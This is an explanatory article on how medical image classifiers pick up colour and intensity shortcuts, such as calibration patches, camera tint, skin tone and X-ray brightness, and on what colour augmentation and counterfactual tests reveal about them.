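# Colour shortcuts in medical image classifiers, and what colour augmentation does to the regions a model relies on

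## Colour, labels and shortcuts in medical images

A medical image classifier takes an image, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray, and returns a probability for each possible diagnosis. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on images that doctors have already labelled with a diagnosis. In dermatology, the usual input is a dermoscopic image, a close-up taken through a handheld skin microscope. Doctors use colour in these images to recognise disease, but colour also varies with the camera, the lighting and the patient's skin, and a classifier can base its diagnosis on that variation. The common remedy is colour augmentation, in which developers randomly change the colours of the training images but keep their labels.

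### How a classifier learns from labels

Training starts from a collection of images, each with a label such as "benign" or "melanoma" (the most life-threatening form of skin cancer). The network gives every label a probability, and a loss function turns those probabilities into one number that measures the error. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, which for a single image equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.01 for a confident correct answer (*p* = 0.99), 0.69 for *p* = 0.5 and 4.6 for a confident mistake (*p* = 0.01). The training software adjusts the weights many thousands of times to lower the average loss over the training images.

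Nothing in that loss refers to the disease. If one network measures the irregularity of a mole's border and another measures the tint of the skin around it, but both produce the same probabilities, they have the same loss. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this kind of learning picks up any feature that suffices to separate the labels in the data at hand. It often picks up an unintended feature even when the intended one is available. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that the unintended feature may be simpler to learn or less noisy than the relevant one. A yellow cast over a whole photograph is both simpler to learn and less noisy. Melanomas differ from one another in many ways, whereas the cast looks much the same in every picture from the same camera.

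Ordinary testing does not reveal that a classifier relies on a misleading feature. Developers usually test on a random subset of their images, which come from the same sources as the training images, so the feature works equally well on both. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. Only a test set that broke the link between location and shape could show that the network had learned location.

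Some evidence suggests that neural networks favour colour over other features. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built a training set of simple synthetic shapes in which colour, shape, scale and orientation always varied together, so that any one of them predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images where the cues pointed to different labels, so each network's answer showed which cue it had learned. All three types of network relied on colour far more than on any other cue, with accuracy near 100% when colour defined the right answer. Two of the three types did no better than chance when any other cue defined it. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that this happens because a rule based on colour has a very short description, and far more settings of the weights implement simple rules than complicated ones. Flat shapes in a few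 pure colours are very different from images of skin, so the experiment supports a general tendency but doesn't show how strongly any medical classifier relies on colour.

### How an image file stores colour

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel normally holds three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue light (RGB), usually from 0 to 255. A pixel of light skin might have the values (200, 150, 130). If a different camera records blue at about three quarters of that strength, the same skin becomes (200, 150, 100) and the whole picture looks yellower.

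RGB suits screens but is awkward for describing such a change, because people don't describe colours as mixtures of three lights. Software therefore often converts the three numbers into hue, saturation and value (HSV). Value is the largest of the three numbers. Saturation is the gap between the largest and the smallest, divided by the largest, so a grey pixel has saturation 0. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. In the example, the value stays at 200, the saturation rises from 0.35 to 0.50, and the hue turns from about 17° to 30°, away from red towards yellow.

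Value is a crude measure of brightness, because pure blue and pure white can have the same value although the white looks far brighter. CIELAB, a colour space designed to follow human perception more closely, has a separate lightness axis, L\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white. Its other two axes run from green to red (a\*) and from blue to yellow (b\*). Both versions of the skin pixel have a lightness of about 66, so the camera changed the colour but barely changed the lightness. Researchers who want to separate a tint from the darkness of the skin often work in CIELAB for this reason.

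A radiograph has no colour. An X-ray detector measures how much radiation passes through the body at each point and records one number per pixel. Dense bone absorbs more radiation than air-filled lung, and by convention it appears whiter. Developers often copy the single number into all three RGB channels so that a network built for photographs can take the image as input. The copies add no information, and the resulting image has zero saturation and undefined hue. Intensity can still vary between hospitals, in brightness, contrast and the overall distribution of pixel values.

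### Shortcuts, and the three roles of colour

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and can fail to predict it in other data. A colour shortcut is based on hue, saturation, brightness or tint, and its greyscale counterpart in radiology is an intensity shortcut. Researchers also use the terms spurious correlation, confounder and "Clever Hans" behaviour, the last named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a spurious correlation as a property of a dataset that becomes a problem only when a model relies on it. A dataset may contain a misleading tint that a particular network never uses, so inspecting the images cannot replace testing the network.

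Whether a colour counts as a shortcut depends on what produced it. Some colour is a sign of disease. In *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images*, Madooei and Drew (2016) explain that melanin, the main skin pigment, looks black near the surface, brown at the junction between the outer and inner skin, and grey to blue when it lies deeper. Blue can therefore be a clue that a melanoma has grown downwards. Blood adds pinks and reds, and scarring or loss of pigment adds white. Benign lesions usually show one or two colours, while melanomas frequently show three or more. In *Dermoscopy of External Ear Melanocytic Lesions*, Żółkiewicz, Thomas and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 145 pigmented lesions of the ear, with a mean of 4.1 colours in malignant lesions and 2.1 in benign ones. Redness, or erythema, is another sign of disease.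 It comes from increased blood supply and accompanies injury, infection and inflammation.

Some colour in medical images comes from how the picture was taken, including the lighting, the camera and objects in the frame. A well-known example involves the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, the standard public repository of dermoscopic images. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports coloured calibration patches in 46% of the benign images retrieved from the archive and in none of the malignant ones.

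The colours in an image also depend on the patient's skin tone, which doctors commonly record on the Fitzpatrick scale. The scale sorts skin into six types by its colour and its response to the sun, from type I, which is the palest and always burns without tanning, to type VI, which is dark brown or black and does not burn. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) points out that the healthy skin around a lesion carries no diagnostic information, but a model can still use its tone to predict the diagnosis if one diagnosis appears more often on lighter skin in the training images. Melanoma is more common in people with light skin, so, unlike a camera's tint, skin tone would still correlate with the diagnosis to some extent even if the data were collected carefully. It is still a poor basis for judging a particular lesion, and relying on it makes a model more likely to miss melanoma in patients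 with dark skin.

All three roles share the same pixels, which makes them hard to separate. If the earlier camera that weakens blue photographs a blue-grey area of a melanoma with the values (90, 95, 120), it records roughly (90, 95, 92), an almost neutral grey, and the clue to deep pigment is nearly lost. Skin tone interferes in a similar way. Attia and Mukherjee note that erythema often looks purple, brown or grey on Fitzpatrick types V and VI. Even a genuine sign of disease therefore has no single colour that a classifier could learn and apply to everyone. The evidence on colour counts is also limited in skin tone, because every patient in the ear study had skin of types I to III.

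### How a tint comes to predict cancer

In a hypothetical example of the mechanism, a developer pools 1,000 images from each of two clinics. Clinic A is a referral hospital that mostly sees patients with suspicious lesions, and its camera gives every picture a yellow tint. Clinic B screens the general public with a camera that adds no tint.

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (yellow tint) | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
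| Clinic B (neutral) | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Both | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

The rule "yellow means malignant" is right for 800 images from clinic A and 900 from clinic B, so its accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, is 1,700 out of 2,000, or 85%. A rule based on the lesion itself that was right 80% of the time would score worse. Using the tint also lowers the cross-entropy loss. A network that predicted the overall proportion of cancers, 45%, for every image would have an average loss of 0.69. Predicting 80% for yellow images and 10% for neutral ones lowers the loss to 0.41, even though these predictions use no information about the lesions.

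A network can combine evidence from the lesion and the tint, which is harder to spot than relying on the tint alone. If a mole's appearance leaves the diagnosis completely open, the best prediction for the pooled data is an 80% chance of malignancy when the picture is yellow and 10% when it is neutral. The tint barely changes predictions for clear cases, but predictions for doubtful ones, where a doctor would most want help, depend largely on which camera took the picture.

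Now a third clinic buys the yellow camera and uses it for general screening, where 100 in every 1,000 lesions are malignant. The tint rule labels every lesion malignant, so its accuracy falls to 10%, while the lesion rule stays at 80%. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a pneumonia classifier did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

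Accuracy can also mislead when one diagnosis is much more common than the other, so researchers usually report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as well. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that relies on a shortcut can still have a high AUC. In the pooled data, scoring images by tint alone gives an AUC of 0.85. Calculating the AUC separately for each clinic reveals the shortcut, because all images from the same clinic have the same tint, so every comparison is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5.

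Real collections can be at least as lopsided. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes a widely used training set of 10,015 dermoscopic images in seven diagnostic classes, collected at a university hospital in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland and released through the ISIC archive. One part consists of 3,954 images from a camera system that the Vienna hospital uses to monitor high-risk patients with many moles. It contains 24 melanomas, or 0.6%. Another part, 3,363 images that the same hospital took mainly with a different device, contains 680, or 20%. A network that could recognise the device could therefore use it as a strong clue to the diagnosis, without using the lesion itself. This is an inference from the counts; Tschandl and colleagues did not test whether networks do this. They manually corrected images with a visible yellow or green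 hue for the benefit of human readers, which probably removed some of the differences in tint but may have left subtler ones.

Accuracy can also be misleading on HAM10000. Benign moles make up 6,705 of its images, so a program that always answered "benign mole" would be 67% accurate. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* therefore recommends the AUC and several other measures alongside accuracy. The images are also strongly skewed towards light skin, so a good score is little evidence of how well a classifier works for patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI.

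### Changing the training images

A developer can rebalance the two-clinic data by repeating images from the underfilled cells of the table, here the benign lesions of clinic A and the malignant ones of clinic B, to weaken the link between clinic and diagnosis. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses the same kind of table and the same method. To rebalance this way, the developer must know which property is misleading and have a record of it for each image.

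A less demanding method is data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example by flipping or rotating them, but keeps their labels. The network then has to give the same answer for many versions of one image. Colour augmentation does this with colour, most often through colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue over the whole image. If the changes were large enough to make the two clinics' tints indistinguishable, yellow would no longer predict malignancy, and relying on it would no longer lower the loss. However, the same changes would also alter the blue-grey of the melanoma.

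Removing one cue also doesn't guarantee that the network will turn to the right one. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of their set of predictive cues, the networks relied on scale instead. In a skin image, the replacement might be the lesion's border or a ruler at the edge of the frame. To find out which regions a model relies on, researchers often use an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which scores each region of an image by its estimated contribution to the model's prediction. The highest-scoring part is the attended region, and researchers can compare it before and after colour augmentation. The question is whether training can remove misleading colour without also removing useful colour or making the model rely on worse evidence.

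## How colour cues drive decisions in skin and other camera images

Researchers look for colour shortcuts in two main ways. In a counterfactual test, they change one property of an image, such as its tint, and record whether a particular classifier's prediction changes. They can also build a colour-only baseline, a simple model that receives only a few colour statistics from each image. Its accuracy measures how well colour alone predicts the label in a given dataset.

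### Coloured objects beside the lesion

The calibration patches in the ISIC archive appeared only in benign images, so a network could learn that a patch means "benign". Nauta and colleagues measured this in 2021 with VGG16, an older network design with 13 layers that extract visual patterns and three that turn them into a diagnosis. They took a version already trained on general images, kept the first 13 layers fixed and trained only the last three on 80% of their 21,804 images. They set the probability threshold for calling a lesion malignant at 0.4, slightly below one half, to catch more cancers.

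They then edited the test images, removing patches by inpainting, in which another network fills a masked area with plausible skin. They also cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. Discarding any image in which the patch covered part of the lesion left 361 malignant images. As a remedy, they inpainted every patch in the training images and trained a second classifier on the result. In the table, specificity is the share of benign images that a classifier labels correctly, and sensitivity is the same share for malignant images.

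| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch (specificity) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Same images, patch removed (specificity) | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, no patch (sensitivity) | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Same images, patch inserted (sensitivity) | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Inserting a patch changed the original classifier's diagnosis from malignant to benign in 69.5% of the 361 images. The classifier now missed almost four in five of the cancers it had previously caught. A pasted patch also hides some skin, so Nauta and colleagues inpainted exactly the area the patch had covered as a control. The predictions hardly changed, which leaves the patch itself as the cause.

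Removing patches had a smaller effect, flipping the classifier's prediction on 21.1% of the benign images. One likely reason is that the benign lesions photographed with patches were easier to classify. The original classifier's specificity was 0.537 on benign images that never had a patch, compared with 0.788 on patched images after inpainting. Its specificity over all benign test images was 0.750, and a developer who saw only that overall result would have had no reason to suspect the patches.

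The remedy only partly worked. Overall performance barely changed, and removing patches no longer mattered, but inserting one still flipped the prediction for 33.5% of the malignant images. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the retrained classifier's predictions became unreliable because its training images contained no patches. Deleting an object from the training images stops a network from linking it to a diagnosis, but also leaves no examples from which the network can learn that the object is irrelevant. Pasting patches into images of both classes would supply such examples, though the study did not try this.

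Inpainting may also introduce a shortcut, because only benign training images contained inpainted areas. Nauta and colleagues saw little sign of this. However, when they inpainted random areas of images without patches, the retrained classifier's sensitivity fell by 0.075, compared with 0.032 for the original classifier. A larger drop would be expected if the retrained classifier had learned to associate inpainting with benign lesions, but this is weak evidence because some of the inpainted areas overlapped the lesion.

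The patches are also an imperfect example of a colour shortcut because they have a distinctive shape as well as a distinctive colour, and the experiment always added or removed both together. The experiment shows that the classifier used a coloured object, but a grey patch of the same shape might have had some of the same effect.

Surgical ink raises a similar problem. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove, so ink can appear beside lesions they already suspect. Nauta and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a melanoma recognition network by Winkler and colleagues as evidence that such markings can impair classification. Nauta and colleagues' own tests hint that rulers can also influence predictions. Inpainting the ruler markings lowered the predicted probability of malignancy in a small number of images, and rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions in the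 ISIC data.

### Colour balance and background skin

A tint covers the entire picture, so a developer can't cut it out like a patch. To find out which diffuse cues classifiers use, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five systems that distinguish melanoma from benign look-alikes. These were two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection; two academic models, DeepDerm and ModelDerm; and a smaller reconstruction of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition, labelled SIIM-ISIC in the audit. The figures below come from the May 2023 preprint. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the audit that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*.

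For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative network to alter photographs of skin to reach a target score. Training penalised unrealistic images, scores that missed the target and versions that strayed too far from the original photograph. The network could then produce two versions of one photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. If the malignant version had darker pigment and fewer hairs, the classifier was probably using pigment and hair. The researchers penalised changes to the photograph much less than the original method did, so that the differences would be visible. The images therefore show which changes can move a score, but not how small a change would be enough.

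Two dermatologists compared the pairs, which came from 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs taken without a skin microscope. They recorded every difference they saw, without knowing which version the classifier considered malignant. For every classifier, the difference they recorded most often was how dark the lesion was. The number of colours in the lesion also influenced the scores. Dermatologists use both signs themselves, so much of the classifiers' reliance on colour was medically sensible.

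Other differences had no such justification. In the dermoscopic pairs, the background skin was often pinker in one version. The dermatologists noted this in 42% of the pairs for SIIM-ISIC, the highest share for any of the classifiers. The pink usually covered the image evenly, as a change in lighting or colour balance would, whereas inflamed skin tends to be red in places. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma rated them as more malignant. A dependable sign of disease should have shifted the classifiers' ratings in the same direction, so this suggests that each had learned a quirk of its own training data.

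Generated images can change several things at once, so DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the finding with a direct counterfactual test. They shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed distance in CIELUV, a relative of the CIELAB colour space, without redrawing anything. The shift was visible but plausible for a real photograph. The classifiers responded in the same directions as before, and the largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's malignancy score. This is strong evidence that tint affects the output, but weaker evidence about harm, because an average change in score doesn't show how many diagnoses changed. The test also doesn't identify which part of the image was responsible, because the shift coloured both the lesion and the surrounding skin.

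In the clinical photographs, darker background skin was the second most common difference overall, and it consistently went with a malignant prediction. The effect was most prominent in SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The cause is uncertain. Sometimes the darkening surrounded the lesion and made it look larger, or deepened an existing shadow, and sometimes it spread over all the skin. It is also impossible to tell from the generated images whether the darkening represents a patient's skin tone, dim lighting or a short exposure. DeGrave and colleagues consider all of these worrying because manufacturers have often designed cameras to render light skin well, so a classifier that responds only to lighting could still treat patients with dark skin differently. Attia and Mukherjee's *CAMEO* (2026) examined the background more directly by changing its tone and counting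 how many predictions flipped.

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that an attribution map can show that a classifier depends on a small object, but would probably not reveal most of the attributes their audit found, because colours and textures overlap or spread across the image. If a map highlights a lesion, the classifier may be using the lesion's shape, its pigment or a tint visible there.

The three academic designs in the audit date from 2017 to 2020, so its results describe an earlier generation of classifiers. The results still show that dependence on colour balance was not limited to one network or training set.

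### Contrast between the lesion and the skin

Classifiers can also depend on how far a lesion stands out from the skin around it. In *DDI-CoCo* (2024), researchers examined this dependence in the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) collection, which contains 656 clinical photographs with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. They sampled three points on each lesion and three on nearby healthy skin, averaged the colours of each set and calculated the contrast with a formula from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. The guidelines' purpose is to make text on web pages readable. The formula is

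contrast = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the relative luminances, a measure of emitted light from 0 to 1, of the lighter and the darker colour. The result runs from 1 for equal luminance to 21 for black on white. A brown lesion with RGB values (90, 60, 50) has a contrast of about 3.8 on light skin of (200, 150, 130), but only about 1.3 on dark skin of (110, 75, 60). The formula ignores hue, so a red lesion on brown skin of equal luminance would score 1 even though the difference might be easy to see. What the researchers call colour contrast is therefore a contrast in lightness.

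After 14 images with abnormal scores were excluded, the rest were divided at the median into 314 high-contrast and 328 low-contrast images. Three networks of different designs, all trained on the ISIC 2019 dermoscopic images, had a higher AUC on the high-contrast group. That group included 44% of the images of the lightest skin types and 45% of those of the darkest, so the split did not simply separate light skin from dark. The networks did clearly worse on dark skin among low-contrast images, but skin tone made almost no difference among high-contrast images.

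This result suggests that some of the apparent skin-tone problem is a problem with faint lesions, but it does not establish a colour shortcut. The researchers compared different photographs rather than changing the contrast within one, so the groups may also have differed in disease or photographic quality. Faint lesions may be harder for both people and networks to diagnose because their borders and internal structure are less visible.

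The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers continued training the networks on 80% of the DDI images and tested them on the remainder. For Inception V3, the oldest of the three designs, the AUC was 0.810 on high-contrast images and 0.809 on low-contrast ones. For the largest network, a Swin Transformer, the figures were 0.852 and 0.832. But each test set contained only about 130 images, so a small gap could easily be missed even with five repetitions. Some of the improvement may also have come from training on clinical photographs, which the networks had not seen before. *DDI-CoCo* adds a caution that applies to colour augmentation: adjusting the contrast of a whole image will not necessarily correct a bias tied to the contrast between lesion and skin.

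### Saturation in ear photographs

A misleading colour cue can carry over from one hospital's images to another's, so developers' usual check for shortcuts, testing a classifier on images from another hospital, can miss it. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2025) found such a cue in a study of ear disease, *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*. They examined three public collections of images, from Chile, Ohio and Türkiye, taken through an otoscope, the instrument doctors use to look at the eardrum. The task was to tell normal ears from abnormal ones.

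One of their colour-only baselines used a single number per image, the standard deviation of saturation across its pixels. If every pixel has a saturation of 0.4, the standard deviation is 0. If half the pixels have a saturation of 0.2 and half 0.6, the mean is still 0.4 but the standard deviation is 0.2. The number contains no information about where colours are or the shape of anything in the image. The researchers used it in a logistic regression, a simple model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The table gives each model's AUC on held-out images from its own collection and on the other two collections.

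| Trained on | Own held-out images | Chile | Ohio | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.89 | – | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Ohio | 0.86 | 0.85 | – | 0.66 |
| Türkiye | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.87 | – |

The models trained in Chile and Türkiye both had an AUC of 0.87 in Ohio, although the Türkiye model was close to chance on its own held-out images. The scores match because AUC depends only on how a model ranks the images, and logistic regression with a single input can only rank them from low to high or from high to low. All three models learned that a wider spread of saturation means disease, so they ranked the images identically. The 0.87 is therefore a property of the Ohio images, where a randomly chosen abnormal image has a wider spread than a randomly chosen normal one 87% of the time. The external test could not expose the cue because Chile and Ohio share it, so on the usual reading the Chile model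 would appear to have generalised almost perfectly.

When the researchers gave the model the mean and standard deviation of hue, saturation and value, the AUC rose slightly to 0.91 in Chile but fell to 0.76 in Ohio. The additional statistics included average brightness, which was lower in abnormal images from Chile but had no clear association with disease in Ohio. External testing can catch this kind of cue.

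Xu and colleagues describe these colour features as clinically irrelevant and attribute the differences in saturation to lighting and camera settings. But diseased ears may really have different colours. A third of the abnormal images from Chile show earwax and another third show white deposits on the eardrum. Either could widen the range of saturation against pink tissue. All the abnormal ears from Ohio have fluid behind the eardrum, which can also alter its appearance. The study has no photographs of the same ears under different settings, so it can't separate the two explanations.

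Some of the evidence suggests an effect of photography. Earwax and chronic infection make up 67% of the abnormal images in Chile and 58% in Türkiye, yet the AUC for saturation is 0.85 in one and 0.66 in the other. If those conditions produced the cue, it should be more similar in the two countries, although the remaining diseases differ. The style of the Ohio images also varies with the diagnosis. Normal images usually show the whole eardrum, while abnormal ones often show only part of it, and one group of 117 images with a similar style contains no abnormal ears. The cue most likely comes from both disease and photography, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

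In the study's second experiment, the researchers covered the centre of every image with a black ellipse to hide the eardrum, then trained and tested four deep networks on what was left. The largest ellipse reached the edges of the image and left only the corners, about a fifth of the area. On held-out images from the same collection, the AUC was still between 0.93 and 0.97 in Chile and between 0.91 and 0.95 in Ohio, but close to chance in Türkiye. The networks trained on masked images from Chile or Ohio did much worse on the other collections, with AUCs between 0.33 and 0.76, so what they had learned from the corners was mostly specific to one source.

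All of these networks were trained with colour jitter and still found a cue outside the eardrum. But the study had no comparison without jitter, and the corners contain information other than colour, such as skin texture and the framing of the picture, so the result can't show whether jitter failed to suppress a colour cue or suppressed it and the networks used something else.

Near-duplicate images explain part of the result in Chile. The 880 images came from only 180 patients, and 84 of the 160 held-out images had a nearly identical copy in the training set. A network can recognise such an image without learning anything about disease. On held-out images with no near-duplicate, the AUC under the largest mask fell to between 0.73 and 0.82, still well above chance. In Ohio, only 6 of 72 test images had a near-duplicate, so repetition can't explain the scores there. The saturation baseline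 is less vulnerable because a model with one input can't memorise pictures, but repeated images from the same patients make its results look more certain than they are.

### What a colour-only baseline can establish

A more recent study applied colour-only baselines to histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories stain the nearly transparent tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Beyond Morphology*, discarded all information about the position of pixels and kept only summaries of their colours. Their most compact version used nine numbers, three for each of the red, green and blue channels. For a channel with pixel values *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, these were

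- the mean, μ = (1/*n*) Σ *p*ⱼ
- the standard deviation, σ = √[(1/*n*) Σ (*p*ⱼ − μ)²]
- the skewness, *s* = ∛[(1/*n*) Σ (*p*ⱼ − μ)³], which is positive when a few pixels are much brighter than the rest.

They also tried histograms, which count how many pixels fall into each range of values, and passed each set of numbers to four standard classifiers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so guessing between two classes gives 50%. The best combination reached 89% in separating benign from malignant breast tissue at 100× magnification, and 87% for normal and abnormal colon tissue. Using colour to identify nine types of colon tissue gave 74% accuracy, where chance is 11%. Colour was much less useful for distinguishing four subtypes of breast cancer, where the best score was 38% and chance is 25%.

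The highest scores warrant caution because Kheiri and colleagues do not describe how they separated training from test images, and they report no test on data from outside each collection. If tissue from the same patient appeared in both sets, the scores would be too high. For breast tissue at 200× magnification, the best balanced accuracy for benign against malignant was 39% across 12 combinations of features and classifiers. This is clearly below the 50% expected by chance, although the researchers call it close to chance, and reversing every answer would give at least 61%. Their explanation, that fine structure matters more than colour at high magnification, could account for a score near 50% but not for one this low. The scores for the four cancer subtypes at 100× and 200× are also identical in 11 of 12 cases, so there may be an error in the experiment or in the table.

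Even with a flawless baseline, we would not know why cancerous tissue differs in colour. Kheiri and colleagues give two possible reasons. Malignant nuclei often contain more DNA and absorb more haematoxylin, which would be a sign of disease. Laboratories also use different staining recipes and scanners, and if one laboratory supplies most of the cancers, its recipe becomes a shortcut. Both would raise the baseline's accuracy in the same way. The researchers nevertheless conclude that colour could serve as a cheap screening tool, which would be safe only if most of the signal came from the disease.

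A high baseline does not prove that a deep network trained on the same images uses colour, since the network may find shape or texture more useful. Showing that it uses colour requires a counterfactual test, such as the colour shift by DeGrave and colleagues. A low baseline does not rule out colour use either, because statistics for a whole image can miss a small object. If a calibration patch covers 2% of a picture and is 100 units bluer than the skin it hides, it raises the average blue value by only 2 units out of 255, but a network can easily detect the patch.

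Developers can make the baseline more informative by restricting which pixels or images it uses. A model that predicts melanoma from only the healthy skin around a lesion can't be using the lesion's pigment. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital and camera removes differences between them, as in the hypothetical two-clinic data. If colour still predicts the label within each hospital and camera, the signal is more likely to come from the disease, although it could also come from a link between diagnosis and skin tone.

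## The radiology counterpart: brightness, contrast and added colour

Most radiographs, CT scans and MRI scans have no colour, so the dermatology findings about tint and skin tone don't apply to them directly. The radiology evidence mainly concerns intensity shortcuts. Colour matters only where equipment or software adds it, as in ultrasound images that show blood flow.

### From the scanner to the pixel values

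A radiograph goes through several steps before it reaches a network, and each step can leave traces of the hospital, the device or the patient. For a single tissue, the amount of radiation that reaches the detector is

*I* = *I*₀ e^(−μ*d*),

where *I*₀ is the radiation that enters, *d* is the thickness of the tissue and μ is how strongly it absorbs X-rays. Software usually takes the logarithm, which turns the formula into log *I*₀ − μ*d*. Doubling the exposure then adds the same amount, log 2, to every pixel and shifts the brightness of the whole image. Raising the voltage of the X-ray tube has a different effect. It narrows the gap in absorption between bone and soft tissue, which lowers the contrast. Manufacturers' software corrects for some of these differences, but each manufacturer does so in its own way.

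The patient also affects the settings. Large bodies absorb and scatter more radiation, so many machines raise the exposure automatically, and the extra scatter lowers the contrast. If a patient is too ill to stand, staff usually bring a portable machine to the bed, and the beam normally enters from the front of the chest instead of the back. A network that can recognise images from a portable machine can use this to help predict how ill the patient is, without using any sign of disease in the lungs.

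CT scanners report absorption on a standard scale of Hounsfield units, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. The scale covers more levels than a person can distinguish on a screen, so radiologists use windowing, which maps a chosen range of raw values to the displayed greys. For a window with centre *L* and width *W*, a raw value *h* becomes

grey = 255 × (*h* − *L* + *W*/2) / *W*,

and anything below 0 or above 255 becomes pure black or pure white. With a typical soft-tissue window (*L* = 40, *W* = 400), muscle at 60 units has a grey value of 140 and lung tissue at −800 units is black. With a typical lung window (*L* = −600, *W* = 1,500), the same muscle is almost white at 240, and the lung tissue is a visible dark grey at about 94. If one hospital exports its scans with the first window and another uses the second, a network can tell the hospitals apart by brightness alone, even if they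 own identical scanners.

MRI has no equivalent of the Hounsfield scale, so its raw values depend on the scanner and its settings. X-ray intensities are not standardised either, as Morra, Piano and colleagues (2020) note in *Bridging the gap between Natural and Medical Images through Deep Colorization*.

The last step is file conversion. Medical files often store 4,096 brightness levels per pixel, whereas ordinary image files store 256. A simple conversion stretches each image so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 255. In an image that runs from 0 to 3,000, soft tissue with a raw value of 2,000 then becomes 170. If the image also has a metal marker in the corner with a value of 4,000, the same tissue becomes 128. The marker darkens the rest of the image, and cropping it out after conversion would not undo the change.

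Networks sometimes learn to recognise the hospital an image came from. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 models that did this, and Geirhos and colleagues discuss a similar pneumonia classifier. Neither example isolates the effect of intensity, because markers and positioning also vary between hospitals.

### Recognising race in X-rays

Neural networks can also identify a patient's demographic group from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Black, White or Asian, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. They used three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. The AUC for recognising Black patients was 0.98 or 0.99 on held-out images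 from the collection a network was trained on, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on the other two.

The researchers regard race as a social category, so they looked for physical or medical differences that might explain the result. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. The researchers also list an AUC of 0.75 for a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, well below the main result. They don't explain the difference in the text, so disease may contribute more than the other tests indicate.

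Several experiments tested whether the information was in the image's brightness. The researchers clipped every pixel brighter than 60% of the maximum to that level, to remove most of the information about bone density, and trained new networks on the clipped images. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert, although some bone may have remained visible. A test based on average pixel values for different tissues gave an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level.

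An average discards most of the intensity information, as the ear photographs showed for saturation, so the full distribution is more revealing. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) point out that a model can identify race from an X-ray's greyscale histogram alone. Using only those pixel counts, decision trees can reach an AUC of 0.77 and a simple neural network 0.69. The histogram is therefore a radiological equivalent of a colour-only baseline, and it too can't show whether the histograms differ because of the patients' bodies or because of how staff took the pictures.

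Intensity can't be the whole explanation, because 0.77 is far below 0.98. Gichoya and colleagues also trained networks on images from which a high-pass filter had removed the broad areas of light and dark, leaving only fine detail. The networks still recognised race well, even when radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. They also recognised race after a low-pass filter had removed fine detail, until the images were severely blurred. The information therefore seems to exist at every scale, so removing it at one scale leaves it at the others.

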